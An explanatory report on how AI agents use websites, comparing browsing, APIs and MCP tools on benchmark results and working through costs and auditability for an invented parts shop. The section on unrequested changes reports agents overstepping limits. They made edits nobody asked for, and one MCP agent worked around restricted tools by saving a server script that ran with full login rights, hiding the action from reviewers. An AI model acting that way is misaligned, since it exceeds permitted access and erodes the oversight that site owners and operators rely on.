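# Designing websites and services for AI agents, and keeping what the agents do auditable

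## How AI agents use websites, and what a site can offer them instead

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task through a series of actions, such as opening web pages or calling functions. *Agentic Web* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of booking a flight. The traveller gives the agent one instruction, with a date and a budget, and the agent does the rest. The traveller no longer has to visit the booking sites, set the filters and compare tickets across several tabs.

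Nearly all websites are designed for people to look at, so most agents work as browsing agents, which take in a picture of a page or its code and imitate a visitor's clicks and typing. The site owner (the person or organisation that runs the site) can leave it at that or give agents an alternative to the human page. An alternative may save work and prevent mistakes, and it also changes how much anyone can check afterwards about what the agent did. Those checks matter to both the site owner and the agent operator (whoever runs the agent and answers for what it does).

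In this invented example, a shop sells parts for household appliances, including a pump seal, part number P-1042, for 38 euros. The shop has six in stock. A customer with a leaking dishwasher tells an agent to buy one.

### The browsing loop

*Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) describes how web agents usually work. The agent receives the current page as an observation, the language model chooses an action such as a click, the browser carries it out, and the agent receives the updated page. The model bases each choice on its instruction, the current observation and the history of earlier observations and actions. The loop ends when the model issues a stop action or reaches a step limit, which was 15 in the paper's experiments. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation calls this the "agent loop" and notes that it repeats without user input. In the version that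 Google's *Computer use* documentation describes, the application takes a new screenshot after every action and sends it to the model.

An observation usually includes more than the page. In one of the two set-ups in the benchmark *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), the agent receives at each step the user's instruction, its own last action, any error message, the page's address and a list of the page's elements, with a short identifier on each one it can click. The error message can help the agent recover from a failed action. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) shows an agent trying to click Google's search button while the auto-complete menu covers it. The click fails, but the next observation includes the reason, so the agent can try something else.

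The loop has two weaknesses. First, anything that happens between snapshots, such as a progress bar or a message that fades after two seconds, may never reach the model. Second, the snapshots accumulate, and the benchmark's set-up caps the input at 26,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models take as input and providers charge for). Past that cap, the software replaces the oldest turns with a short summary of facts. By the time the agent reaches the parts shop's checkout, the product page with the price could remain only as a line in that summary.

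### Three forms of the same page

*WebArena* (2023), an early test environment for browsing agents, offered each page in the three forms agents still use: a screenshot, the page's code, and the accessibility tree.

A screenshot shows what a customer would see, including colours, the content of photographs and which box lies on top of which, all of which the other two forms mostly lack. It also works on nearly anything with a screen. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop, mobile and web, uses only screenshots for its main results because some applications may not provide clean structural information. But a screenshot leaves out whatever is not on screen, such as delivery options in a collapsed menu. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that if the "Add to basket" button sits below the visible part of the page, a screenshot agent has to scroll and look again, while an agent with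 the code or the tree may already have the button in its list. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), which draws on a year of running a commercial browser agent, reports that vision models often missed a calendar's small, 24-pixel day cells. Clicking by coordinates also goes wrong when the layout shifts.

Page code means the HTML or the DOM, the browser's live model of the same structure. It includes elements that aren't visible on screen, such as a collapsed menu or a button further down the page, but also a great deal that nobody needs. Vardanyan shows a plain text box for a weight in kilograms that takes over 100 lines of HTML with its wrappers and decorations. In *Beyond Pixels*, Schiepanski and Piël (2025) put the code of the largest real pages on the order of a million tokens, compared with a few thousand for a screenshot.

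The accessibility tree is a simplified list of the page's elements, with their roles and names, which the browser keeps for screen readers and other assistive technology. Vardanyan's 100-line field shrinks to two entries. In the notation that *TimeWarp* (2026) uses for a Wikipedia page, part of the shop's product page might come out as:

```
[41] heading 'Pump seal P-1042'
[42] StaticText '€38.00'
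[43] StaticText '6 in stock'
[44] button 'Add to basket'
```

The tree's quality depends on how the page was built, though. If the developer didn't label the basket button, line 44 reads only "button". Vardanyan found unlabelled controls even in well-known form builders, and help text that was not associated with the field it explained. When a dialog covers the page, the tree may list the buttons underneath as though they were available. Applications that draw their interface on a canvas, as Google Sheets does, provide hardly any elements.

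Whether HTML or the accessibility tree works better depends on the model. Enomoto and colleagues ran 330 office tasks on ServiceNow, a workplace platform, where HTML took an average of 56,653 input tokens per step and the accessibility tree took 6,720. GPT-5.1, on its high reasoning setting, finished 73.3% of the tasks with HTML and 55.8% with the tree. The much smaller gpt-oss-20b did better with the tree, finishing 46.4% of the tasks against 27.6% with HTML. Judging by the error logs, the stronger models seem to have used layout information in the HTML to avoid clicking on covered elements, while the weaker one lost track of the longer input and invented identifiers for elements that did not exist. The researchers did not test the layout explanation directly. Even GPT-5.1 did barely better with HTML at ordering from a catalogue, the task closest to buying a pump seal.

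Many agents combine the forms. Kulikowski and More's *Build agent-friendly websites*, Google's guidance for web developers, describes agents that take a list of elements from the code and the tree and check it against a rendered image of the page. It also says screenshots use many tokens, which is hard to reconcile with Enomoto and colleagues' finding that adding a screenshot to the tree raised the input only from 6,720 tokens to 7,446. Site owners can't choose which forms visiting agents use, so the page built for people has to work with all of them.

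### What a site can provide instead

The smallest step is for the shop to provide structured data, which states its facts in labelled fields of a fixed format, either inside the page's code or in a separate file. For example, the "price" field holds 38, "currency" holds EUR, and "stock" holds 6. The agent no longer has to work out whether the 38 on the page is a price or a diameter in millimetres. However, structured data only provides information, and an agent can't use it to buy a seal.

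An application programming interface (API) is a set of documented requests that one program can send another to get data or have it do something. The shop may well already have one between its web pages and its stock database, with one request that returns the record for P-1042 and another that puts the part in a basket. APIs are meant for developers, who read the documentation beforehand and write code for that one service. Some agents now mix API calls with ordinary browsing, and in published comparisons they have completed more tasks than agents that only browse.

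Tools over MCP remove much of the custom work. A tool is a named function with a description and a defined input format that an agent can call. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for listing and calling tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for writing a separate connection to every data source. The shop runs an MCP server, and the agent's software contains an MCP client. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the client sends a `tools/list` request and gets back each tool's name, plain-language description and input schema. The model reads the descriptions and picks a tool, and the client then sends a `tools/call` request with the arguments. The Model Context Protocol home page lists Claude and ChatGPT among the assistants that support the protocol.

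A web page can also declare the tools it offers to agents. *Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) presents VOIX, a framework in which a developer adds two new kinds of HTML element to a page, one that declares an action and one that states relevant facts. Software in the visitor's browser collects these declarations and passes them to a language model. When the model picks an action, the page's own code performs it. WebMCP, a draft browser interface separate from MCP, uses the same idea.

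### The argument for a separate interface

In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) argue that neither human pages nor developer APIs suit agents. As described above, screenshots of pages leave things out, and page code buries the useful part. APIs usually cover far fewer actions than pages do. For example, a shop's API may return a list of products but have no request for sorting a list the agent already has. An API can also refuse requests after heavy use, and the agent then has to go back to the page. APIs can also be less safe, because an agent with a powerful API key may bypass the password prompts and two-factor checks that people face on the website.

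They propose a third kind of interface, which they name the Agentic Web Interface, and give six principles for its design:

1. Standardised: sites share one structure and one set of actions, so that an agent does not have to relearn each site.
2. Human-centric: the interface preserves people's agency, safety and privacy, and a user can pause the agent and redirect it.
3. Safe: access controls and other guardrails protect users and sites against malicious agents, malicious content and catastrophic failures.
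4. Optimal representations: the agent receives enough information for the task and no more.
5. Efficient to host: agent traffic does not raise the site's total computing load.
6. Developer-friendly: the interface fits the systems that a site's developers already maintain.

Lù and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no prototype, and they expect the design to take many groups and several attempts. The six principles are therefore goals, and a site owner cannot test a server against them. None of them requires a record of what the agent did.

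Their best-known figure is a cost of 40 dollars for a single task. It assumes that the task takes 20 steps, that the agent reads a million tokens of page code at each step, and that a million tokens cost 2 dollars. This is an extreme case at 2025 prices, because a million tokens is the upper end of what researchers have found on a page, and the agent is assumed to read all of it every time. With Enomoto and colleagues' average for HTML, the same 20 steps cost about 2.27 dollars at the same price. With the accessibility tree, they cost 27 cents. Reading HTML does waste money, but on a typical page the waste alone won't force anyone to build a new interface.

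Lù and colleagues also explain why MCP does not already meet their description, though part of their explanation is now out of date. Their first objection was that MCP keeps no state, so an agent with a list of white shoes would have to request the whole list again to get it sorted by price. The July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) went further in that direction and removed sessions altogether. It recommends using a handle instead, an identifier that one tool returns and the agent passes to the next. A developer could give a list of shoes a handle as easily as a shopping basket, so whether the agent has to request the list again now depends on how the tools are written. The second objection, that each MCP server names its own functions and inputs, still holds. In Lù and colleagues' example, a function for fetching a file requires an owner and a repository on GitHub but may require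 a project number on GitLab. Two parts shops could differ in the same way.

### The same order by two routes

An agent making the purchase by browsing might open the shop's home page and find a cookie notice over the search box. It dismisses the notice, types "P-1042" and gets a page of results in which several seals look alike. It opens the right one, reads 38 euros and "6 in stock", and clicks "Add to basket". It closes a panel of recommended products that slides in, then works through the basket, the address form, a calendar with small cells for the delivery date, the payment page and the confirmation. The purchase takes a dozen or more turns of the loop, and the agent has to read a whole page at each.

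By tool call, the agent's software first asks the shop's MCP server for its tools. Say there are four: `find_part`, `create_basket`, `add_item` and `place_order`. The agent calls `find_part` with the part number and receives the name, the price and the stock as labelled fields. It calls `create_basket` and gets a handle. The next call carries that handle:

```json
{
  "name": "add_item",
  "arguments": { "basket_id": "bsk_70c2", "sku": "P-1042", "quantity": 1 }
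}
```

If the agent had asked for seven, the server could have returned an error with the number in stock, six, and the model could have corrected its request. When the agent calls `place_order`, the server can ask for confirmation before placing the order. The client asks the customer, then repeats the call with the answer attached. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

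The short route can leave out information that would reveal a mistake. A customer who looks at the product page might notice from the photograph that the seal is the wrong shape for the pump. If `find_part` returns no image, neither the agent nor anyone reviewing its work can check the shape that way.

### Why auditing belongs to the same design job

Suppose the customer complains a week later that the seal cost 45 euros. If the agent ordered by browsing, the shop's server has a list of the pages and forms that the agent's browser requested. The list doesn't show what the agent looked at on those pages, and actions such as scrolling or opening a menu may never have reached the server. The operator may have screenshots and a list of click coordinates. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues argue that an advantage of browsing agents is that users can verify on the screen what the agent does,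 and they supply a viewer that replays each step with its observation and action. This helps a person watching the screen, but to settle the price later, someone has to find the right screenshot, if the operator kept it, and read the price from it.

The tool call leaves a record of the function's name, its arguments and its result. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, the request's headers also include the method and the tool name, so a gateway in front of the shop's server can log them without reading the message body. Each request also identifies the client software that sent it. The tools that a page declares show what an agent may do, but a log is needed to show what it did, so Schultze and colleagues slightly overstate the role of the declaration alone when they call these tools an "explicit, auditable contract".

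A log can only record what passes through the interface. If `add_item` returns just "OK", the price the agent received at that moment can't be recovered later. If the result includes the price, currency and time, the provenance log (the record of what the agent received and did with it) can include them too. Because the protocol no longer has sessions, the basket handle is the obvious way to link separate calls to one order. Some facts never reach the shop, whatever it builds. In VOIX, the user's words go from the browser to the model provider and never to the website, so the shop can log an order for one P-1042 but not the instruction behind it. The agent operator has to supply that instruction, and matching it to the order is much easier if both sides have kept the same basket handle.

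## Deciding whether to build: what agents gain over browsing

Browsing agents already work on pages built for people, so a separate interface is worth building only if its benefits justify the cost of building and maintaining it. Since 2024, several groups have tested agents on the same tasks with browsing and with API access. In the early tests, agents with API access finished far more tasks than browsing agents. With recent models, the two finish about the same number, and API access mainly saves money and time. Those savings go largely to the agent operator, who pays for the tokens, while the site owner pays for the interface.

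### API access in 2024

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three GPT-4o agents on the 812 tasks of WebArena, which run on copies of working websites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum modelled on Reddit, a map, and the code-hosting platform GitLab. The first agent browsed the sites using the accessibility tree, the second wrote short Python programs that sent requests to each site's API, and the third, a hybrid, could choose either method at every step. The browsing agent finished 14.8% of the tasks, the API agent 29.2% and the hybrid 38.9%.

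One task was to count the changes a particular user had made to a GitLab project. The browsing agent logged in, found the list of changes and scrolled through it until its 15 steps ran out, then answered zero. The API agent got the right number with three lines of code.

The gain depended on what each API covered. GitLab has 988 endpoints (addresses that each accept one kind of request), and success there rose from 12.8% with browsing to 43.9% with the API. On the shop's administration pages, the API agent completed 20.3% of tasks, slightly fewer than the browsing agent's 22.0%. One task there was to delete a product's negative reviews, which no endpoint supported. The hybrid agent looked up the product through the API and deleted the reviews in the browser. It completed 41.2% of the administration tasks.

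The forum's API began with 18 endpoints, none of which let an agent vote on a post. Song and colleagues wrote 13 more without looking at the test tasks, and the API agent's success rate on the forum rose from 9.4% to 18.9%. They also reviewed 100 tasks chosen at random from the whole benchmark. The API agent had completed 33, and another 50 were impossible with the API alone. The agent failed 11 because it sent a faulty request and 6 because it misunderstood the task.

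The API agent finished 33 of the 50 tasks that the APIs made possible, or 66%. The browsing agent finished only 14.8% of all tasks, so at the API agent's 66% rate, an API that covered just 22% of the tasks would have matched it.

API access was also expensive at the time. Song and colleagues report an average cost of about $1.20 per task for the API agent and $0.10 for the browsing agent. The API agent took slightly fewer steps on average, 7.8 against 8.4, but each step carried much more text because the prompt had to list the available endpoints, all 988 of them on GitLab.

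### Four interfaces to the same shops

*MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) describes a test closer to the parts shop, using four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers. Agents were asked to find every offer for a given processor, find the cheapest console of a certain kind, or put a product in the basket and check out. The paper reports 91 tasks, although the categories it lists add up to 83. Each agent ran on four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

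The browsing agent again read the accessibility tree, clicked and typed. The MCP agent called tools that each shop had named and defined in its own way. The NLWeb agent used an interface built on top of MCP. It sent each shop a question in plain language and got back product records in standard fields. The last agent used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It queried a search engine holding the text of all four shops' pages and never visited the shops. It had ready-made functions for baskets and checkout.

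They scored the agents in two ways. The completion rate counts a search task only if the agent returned exactly the right list of offers. F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of returned offers that are correct, with recall, the share of correct offers that the agent returned:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

If five offers for a pump seal are correct and the agent returns four, three of them correct, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.6 and F1 is 0.67. The completion score for that task is zero. Averaged over the four models, the results were:

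| Agent | Completion rate | F1 | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing | 57% | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 s |
| RAG | 68% | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 s |
| MCP | 62% | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 s |
| NLWeb | 64% | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 s |

The difference in success is hard to attribute to the interface, because the agents also used different search engines. The browsing agent used each shop's own search box. The other three used embedding search, which matches a query to products by meaning and can find a "compact keyboard" whose description never uses the word "compact". If a shop used embedding search on its human page too, some of the gap might close. The RAG agent also searched all four shops with one query, while the MCP and NLWeb agents queried each shop separately.

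The results also vary widely by model. With GPT-4.1, the browsing agent completed all of the basket and checkout tasks, while the MCP agent completed 73%. The browsing agent also completed more of the vague searches and the searches for the cheapest offer, and MCP was ahead only for exactly specified products. With GPT-5, MCP completed 93% of the basket and checkout tasks and browsing 67%, so a shop owner who tested with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

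The time and token savings are much more consistent. Browsing took longer on average than MCP with every model, from about two and a half times as long with GPT-5 mini to about eight times as long with GPT-4.1. The browsing agent needed an average of 23 steps per task, and almost all the tokens it used were input. Steiner and colleagues did not use prompt caching, a discount that model providers give on text they have already processed. Caching would probably have reduced the difference in cost.

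### Direct API use and ready-made tool sets

By 2026 the models had improved enough to change the result. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of agent on 729 office tasks, of which 330 were on ServiceNow, 192 on GitLab and 207 on ERPNext, a business administration system. The researchers work for ServiceNow, so they were partly testing their employer's platform.

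The browsing agent could read accessibility trees and take screenshots. The terminal agent had a command line and a folder for files, and wrote its own requests to the platform's API. The third agent had an unmodified MCP server for each platform, which the researchers picked from popular open-source projects. The table shows the share of tasks finished and the average cost per task.

| Model | Browsing | Direct API, from a terminal | Ready-made MCP tools |
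|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 | 32.9%, $0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 | 38.8%, $0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 | 37.1%, $0.11 |

For three of the four models, the scores for browsing and direct API use were within about a point of each other, a difference smaller than their uncertainty. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro finished clearly more tasks through the API. Browsing cost about two to eight times as much as using the API.

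Bechard and colleagues found no significant difference between the terminal agent and the browsing agent on most kinds of task, but on some the gap was large, which the averages don't show. The terminal agent completed 89% of the tasks that involved filling in new records on ServiceNow, against 67% for the browsing agent. It failed every task that involved acting as another user, because that feature depends on cookies in the browser session. The browsing agent completed 95% of those tasks with a couple of clicks.

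#### Why the MCP tools did so badly

In one task, the agents had to order an iPad from a company catalogue. The MCP agent found the iPad but had no tool for ordering it, so it opened a support ticket instead and failed the task. The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools, but 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks needed a function that none of the tools provided.

Missing tools explain only part of the gap. In a rerun of the comparison on 444 tasks of types that all three agents could in principle do, the MCP agents improved to between 52% and 60%, still well behind the terminal agents at 73% to 79%. Often a tool existed but accepted too few fields. A tool for creating an incident might take a handful of inputs where the API behind it takes dozens, so the agent could not complete a task that required one of the missing fields.

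They then gave Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 no command line and a single generic tool, `api_call`, which takes a method, path, body and query, adds the login details and sends the request to the platform's API. Sonnet finished 73.5% of the 729 tasks at $0.15 each, and Opus finished 79.2% at $0.25 each. That is as good as the terminal agent and cheaper than the MCP agent. So most of the deficit came from the narrow tools rather than from MCP itself, since an MCP server can offer a broad tool as easily as a narrow one.

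The parts shop could make the same mistake with its four tools. If `place_order` has no field for a delivery note, an agent whose customer wants the parcel left with a neighbour can't finish the job. A tool as broad as `api_call` would let the agent add the note if the shop's API accepts one, but it would also let the agent send any other request that its login allows.

#### Changes that nobody asked for

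The ServiceNow team scored runs only on whether they produced the requested result, so an agent that accidentally created a second record could still pass. To see how often agents made unrequested changes, the team checked every request to change something in about 2,900 terminal runs and a similar number of MCP runs. On tasks that only asked for information, the terminal agent made an unrequested change in 9 of 465 runs and the MCP agent in 2 of 466. On 200 tasks that each asked for one new record, the terminal agent created two records in two runs, one of which was counted as a success.

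These numbers are low, but one of the failures would be hard to spot. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the MCP agent worked around its missing tools by saving a script that ran on the server with the full rights of its login. A reviewer would see a call to a permitted tool and would have to read the script to learn what it did. Restricting the tools didn't prevent the action, and it made the action harder to review.

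This audit excludes the browsing agent because the researchers couldn't count its changes. In the agent's record, a click that submits a form looks the same as a click that opens a menu. That gives a site owner who has to answer for orders afterwards a reason to build an interface, even where browsing succeeds just as often.

None of the three agents was dependable on repeated work either, so a shop that sees an agent order one seal correctly can't assume it will get the next nine right. ServiceNow's tasks come in 33 types with ten variants each. With Opus 4.6, the terminal agent succeeded on all ten variants for only 41% of the types and the browsing agent for 48%. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 46% and 15%.

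### Time spent loading pages

A site may already have another interface that agents can use, even if its owner never decided to build one. When the shop's product page opens in a browser, the page's code typically requests the current stock from the server. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Mac Gregor Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes Unbrowse, a system that records such requests while an agent browses and adds them to a shared index. Other agents can then send the same requests directly, without opening the page. The first author works for the company behind Unbrowse, which charges for searching the index and for installing the results.

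Across 94 websites, Unbrowse took an average of 950 milliseconds to retrieve facts such as a product's price or a project's star count when the request was already in the local cache. A browser took 3,404 milliseconds to load the page and extract the same facts. On 18 of the sites, the cached request took less than a tenth of a second.

These are best-case figures for Unbrowse, from the third of three runs on one laptop. On 20 sites that were new to the index, the first visit took a median of 8.2 seconds and a mean of 12.4 seconds, because the system had to open the browser, record the traffic and work out the requests. Tham and colleagues estimate that a route saves enough time to make up for the slower first visit after three to five uses. This agrees with their averages, in which the first visit takes about 9 seconds longer than ordinary browsing and each later one saves about 2.5 seconds.

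The browser in this test ran a fixed script, with no language model reading the page or choosing what to click, so the 2.5 seconds cover only loading and rendering. A real browsing agent also waits for the model at every step, so it would probably save more time, but this experiment did not measure how much. The test also did not include placing an order or changing anything on a site.

Agents can use the shop's internal requests whether or not it offers them an interface, which may be the more immediate issue for the shop. Its developers can change those requests at any time without telling anyone, and an agent that relies on one may then fail or misread the reply. Unbrowse retests its read-only routes every six hours for this reason.

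### Results from late 2026

The newest comparisons mostly agree that using a screen no longer puts agents at much of a disadvantage. *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested the same Gemini Flash model on identical operations, carried out either by clicking on a screen or by calling an API, so missing endpoints could not lower the API's scores as they had in 2024. The scores were within four points of each other on all four sets of tasks, and the screen did better on two. However, the tasks were very different from shopping. They included finding a way through a simulated building and marking objects in a video, and the researchers had designed the screens for these tasks, so a cluttered shop page could be harder.

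*GUI vs. CLI* covers more ordinary work, with 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications. The best screen-only agent finished 59.1% of them, and the best agent that used prepared commands finished 48.2%. After the researchers extended the commands with help from the programs that check the results, the command agent's score rose to 69.3%. Commands tuned this way may work better on this test than on new tasks. Still, the 21-point gain from better commands is larger than the original 11-point gap between the two interfaces.

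In August 2026, the company nekuda tested agents on 49 tasks across eight sites (*WindTunnel benchmark run*, 2026). Agents that used tools offered by the page through WebMCP succeeded in 97% of attempts, compared with 84% to 94% for different kinds of browsing. Using the page's tools also cost between a third and an eleventh as much as browsing. The cost advantage grew from 6 times on tasks of one or two steps to nearly 12 times on transactions of eight to fifteen steps. On those longer transactions, however, agents using the page's tools solved 15 of 20 combinations of task and method, while browsing agents solved 16.

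The other test was less conclusive. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared MCP tools with ordinary command-line tools on one software task, using five models and seven agent scaffoldings (the programs that run a model in a loop and give it its tools). Across thirteen matched pairs, the cost ratio between the two interfaces ranged from 0.43 to 29, and repeated runs varied too much to establish which was cheaper. The choice of scaffolding made a larger difference. Only six of 21 runs used the attached MCP tools exclusively, so an owner who builds a tool can't count on agents using it.

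Browsing is now cheap in absolute terms. *WebPageBench* (2026) reports the total cost of running browser-use, an open-source browsing agent, on 152 web tasks. The agent finished 71% of them for $23.65 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 70% for $3.23 with another model. Agents that read page code did better than those that worked from screenshots. One Qwen model finished around 75% of tasks with page code and 48% with screenshots.

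### What has lasted as models improved

The gain in success from API access has shrunk. The clearest evidence is from GitLab, where Song and colleagues and the ServiceNow team both took their tasks from WebArena. In 2024, Song and colleagues found that API access raised success by 31 points. In 2026, the ServiceNow team found browsing ahead by 2 to 10 points with all four leading models. The ServiceNow team had rewritten the tasks and the scoring, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but rewording is unlikely to explain a reversal of that size.

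Their tests with smaller models show the same pattern. On the full set of 729 tasks, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters finished 46.1% through the API and 25.0% by browsing, and Qwen 3.6 with 27 billion finished 54.5% and 34.8%. Both gaps are about 20 points, while most of the leading models show no gap on the same tasks. A site owner whose visitors use small, cheap models still has a good chance of getting more completed orders from an API.

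The hybrid approach has lost most of its advantage as well. In 2024, adding the API to a browsing agent raised its score by 24 points. In 2026, a hybrid agent with a terminal and a browser scored 1.5 points higher than a browsing agent when both used Opus 4.6, and the two scored the same with Sonnet 4.6.

Time savings have held up better. Agents finished shopping tasks about five times as fast through the other interfaces as by browsing in Steiner and colleagues' test, and three to four times as fast with page tools in nekuda's test of August 2026. Cost savings have been less consistent. In 2024, the API agent cost more than the browsing agent. API agents became cheaper once every prompt no longer had to include a long list of endpoints, but that saving can disappear again. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) found that adding tools to browsing agents generally raised their token use, most of all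 when the tool library was very large.

### Cost per completed task

An average cost per attempt makes an agent that gives up early look good. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives the total spent for each task that was actually finished. For browsing in Steiner and colleagues' shops, that is 0.52 / 0.57, or 0.91 dollars. The same sum for the other results gives:

| Test and model | Browsing | MCP tools | Direct API |
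|---|---|---|---|
| Steiner and colleagues, average of four models | $0.91 | $0.44 | not tested |
| Bechard and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $4.56 | $1.55 | $0.77 |
| Bechard and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 | $4.97 | $1.48 | $1.55 |
| Bechard and colleagues, GPT-5.4 Thinking | $0.59 | $0.59 | $0.26 |
| Bechard and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.00 | $0.30 | $0.12 |

With GPT-5.4, the ready-made MCP tools cost about half as much per attempt as browsing, but so many attempts failed that the cost per finished task was the same. The single generic tool cost $0.20 with Sonnet and $0.32 with Opus, the lowest figure for each model. In the shop test, NLWeb cost $0.16 and RAG cost $0.15.

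An operator should also compare models before building anything. With Sonnet 4.6, moving from browsing to direct API use saves $3.79 per finished task. Switching to GPT-5.4 and continuing to browse saves $3.97, with a slightly higher success rate. Operators should be equally cautious about ratios such as the one in Reflex's *Computer use is 45x More Expensive Than Structured APIs*. Reflex is a software company that promotes automatically generated APIs. It compared 551,000 tokens with 12,000 on a single administration panel, and had to adjust the test before the screenshot agent could complete the task.

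None of these figures includes the cost of mistakes. If each failed attempt in the shop test takes $5 of someone's time to fix, browsing costs $4.68 per completed task and MCP costs $3.50. Browsing then costs about a third more than MCP, rather than twice as much. When mistakes are expensive, a few percentage points in the success rate matter more than the price of tokens.

### A break-even rule for the site owner

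The token savings above reach the site owner only if the owner also runs the agents. Otherwise the owner gains when agents complete more orders, or when each order takes less work to handle. An interface pays for itself if

```
N × (g × m + s)  >  B / L + U
```

where N is the number of agent attempts a year, g is the increase in the share that succeed, m is what the owner earns on a completed task, and s is what the owner saves on handling each attempt. On the right, B is the cost of building, L the number of years the interface will last, and U the yearly upkeep.

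Suppose the parts shop earns 10 euros on a typical order and expects to pay 12,000 euros for an interface that lasts three years, plus 2,000 euros a year in upkeep. The interface then costs 6,000 euros a year. If it raises the success rate by 5 percentage points, the difference between browsing and MCP in the shop test, each attempt is worth an extra 0.50 euros and the shop needs 12,000 agent attempts a year to break even. With a rise of 1 point, it needs 60,000. If success doesn't rise at all, as the 2026 results suggest for agents on leading models, extra sales won't cover the cost however many agents visit.

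Even 12,000 may be too low, because some customers whose agent fails will buy the seal themselves on the shop's page, and the shop doesn't lose those sales. But operators might come to prefer shops where an order costs them less, which would raise N. None of the comparisons measured either effect.

Better records affect the remaining term, s. If one attempt in 50 leads to a dispute that costs 20 euros in staff time, and a clear log settles half of these disputes immediately, the saving is 0.20 euros per attempt. Together with the 5-point rise in success, this lowers the threshold to about 8,600 attempts. Without the rise in success, the threshold is 30,000.

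A company that runs agents on its own back-office system also keeps the token savings, and can use a simpler test. It can multiply the number of tasks completed each year by the difference in cost per completed task, then compare the result with the yearly bill. If that bill is 6,000 dollars, the company breaks even at about 1,600 tasks a year with Sonnet 4.6 and about 18,000 with GPT-5.4. The break-even point rises as browsing gets cheaper. At the lowest price in *WebPageBench*, browsing costs about 3 cents per completed task, so even an alternative with no cost per task would need 200,000 tasks a year to justify the same bill.

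The operator's costs also limit what a site could charge for access. Tham and colleagues point out that a rational operator will pay for a shortcut only if the fee is lower than the expected cost of browsing, including waiting time and retries after failures. A shop that tried to recover its costs by charging per call would be competing with its own free web pages.

B is the largest uncertainty in most of these sums. A shop that already has an API covering search, basket and checkout may need only a thin layer on top, and the generic-tool result suggests that even a very simple one can work well. A shop with no API has to build nearly everything, and its API must cover almost every task before agents that use only the API can match today's browsing agents. In 2024, covering less than a quarter of tasks would have been enough. At a few hundred agent visits a year, the money is better spent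 on improving the pages those agents already read.

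## Making ordinary pages easier for agents to read and operate

Improving the pages a site already has is the cheapest way to help agents, and the work stays useful if the owner later builds a separate interface. Agents will need ordinary pages for a while. International Business Times' *Design Your Agent for the Messy, Human-First Web* (2026) calls adoption of the newer agent standards "patchy at best". Most of the changes are plain web development, and they also help people, especially those who use screen readers.

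### How the browser builds the accessibility tree

The browser computes the accessibility tree from the page's code. It leaves out elements that the stylesheet hides or that the developer has marked `aria-hidden="true"`, then gives each remaining element a role. A `<button>` automatically gets the role "button", and an `<a>` with an address gets the role "link". A `<div>`, which is a general-purpose container, gets no useful role unless the developer adds one.

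Next, the browser works out a name. For a button, it first looks for a label in ARIA, a set of extra attributes for assistive technology. If there isn't one, it uses the text inside the button. Finally, it adds states such as "disabled" or "expanded". It repeats these steps whenever the page changes.

Suppose the parts shop's checkout page has a green box with a tick in it, and clicking the box places the order:

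```html
<div class="green-box" onclick="placeOrder()">
  <img src="tick.svg">
</div>
```

A customer would recognise this as a button, but the tree entry has no name and no role that suggests clicking:

```
[61] generic
[62] image
```

The better version is shorter:

```html
<button type="button" onclick="placeOrder()">Place order</button>
```

```
[61] button 'Place order'
```

An agent that also takes screenshots may work out what the green box does, so the bad version won't always fail. If a developer can't use a real button, Kulikowski and More recommend adding `role="button"` and a `tabindex`, which lets keyboard users reach the element, but the element still needs a name.

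An ARIA label overrides the visible text, so a wrong label is worse than none. If a developer copies a Cancel button to make a "Place order" button and forgets to remove `aria-label="Cancel"`, the new button's entry in the accessibility tree is `button 'Cancel'`, while the customer sees "Place order". AI coding tools make similar mistakes. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) found that in several runs, coding agents given general accessibility instructions added longer ARIA labels that no longer matched the visible text. In *LLM Based Web Accessibility Repair* (2026), some automated repairs put `aria-hidden` on containers that held working controls. Using native elements such as `<button>` avoids most of these mistakes.

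Screen readers also read ARIA labels aloud, so a label written to steer agents could confuse a blind customer. Flanagan (2026) points out in *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* that nobody yet knows whether business spending on agents will help or harm accessibility for people.

### Labels, loading, layout and addresses

Form fields need names too. A developer can name a postcode field by linking the word "Postcode" above the box to the field with `<label for="postcode">`. Without that link, an agent reading the accessibility tree may find three unnamed text boxes and have to guess which one takes the postcode.

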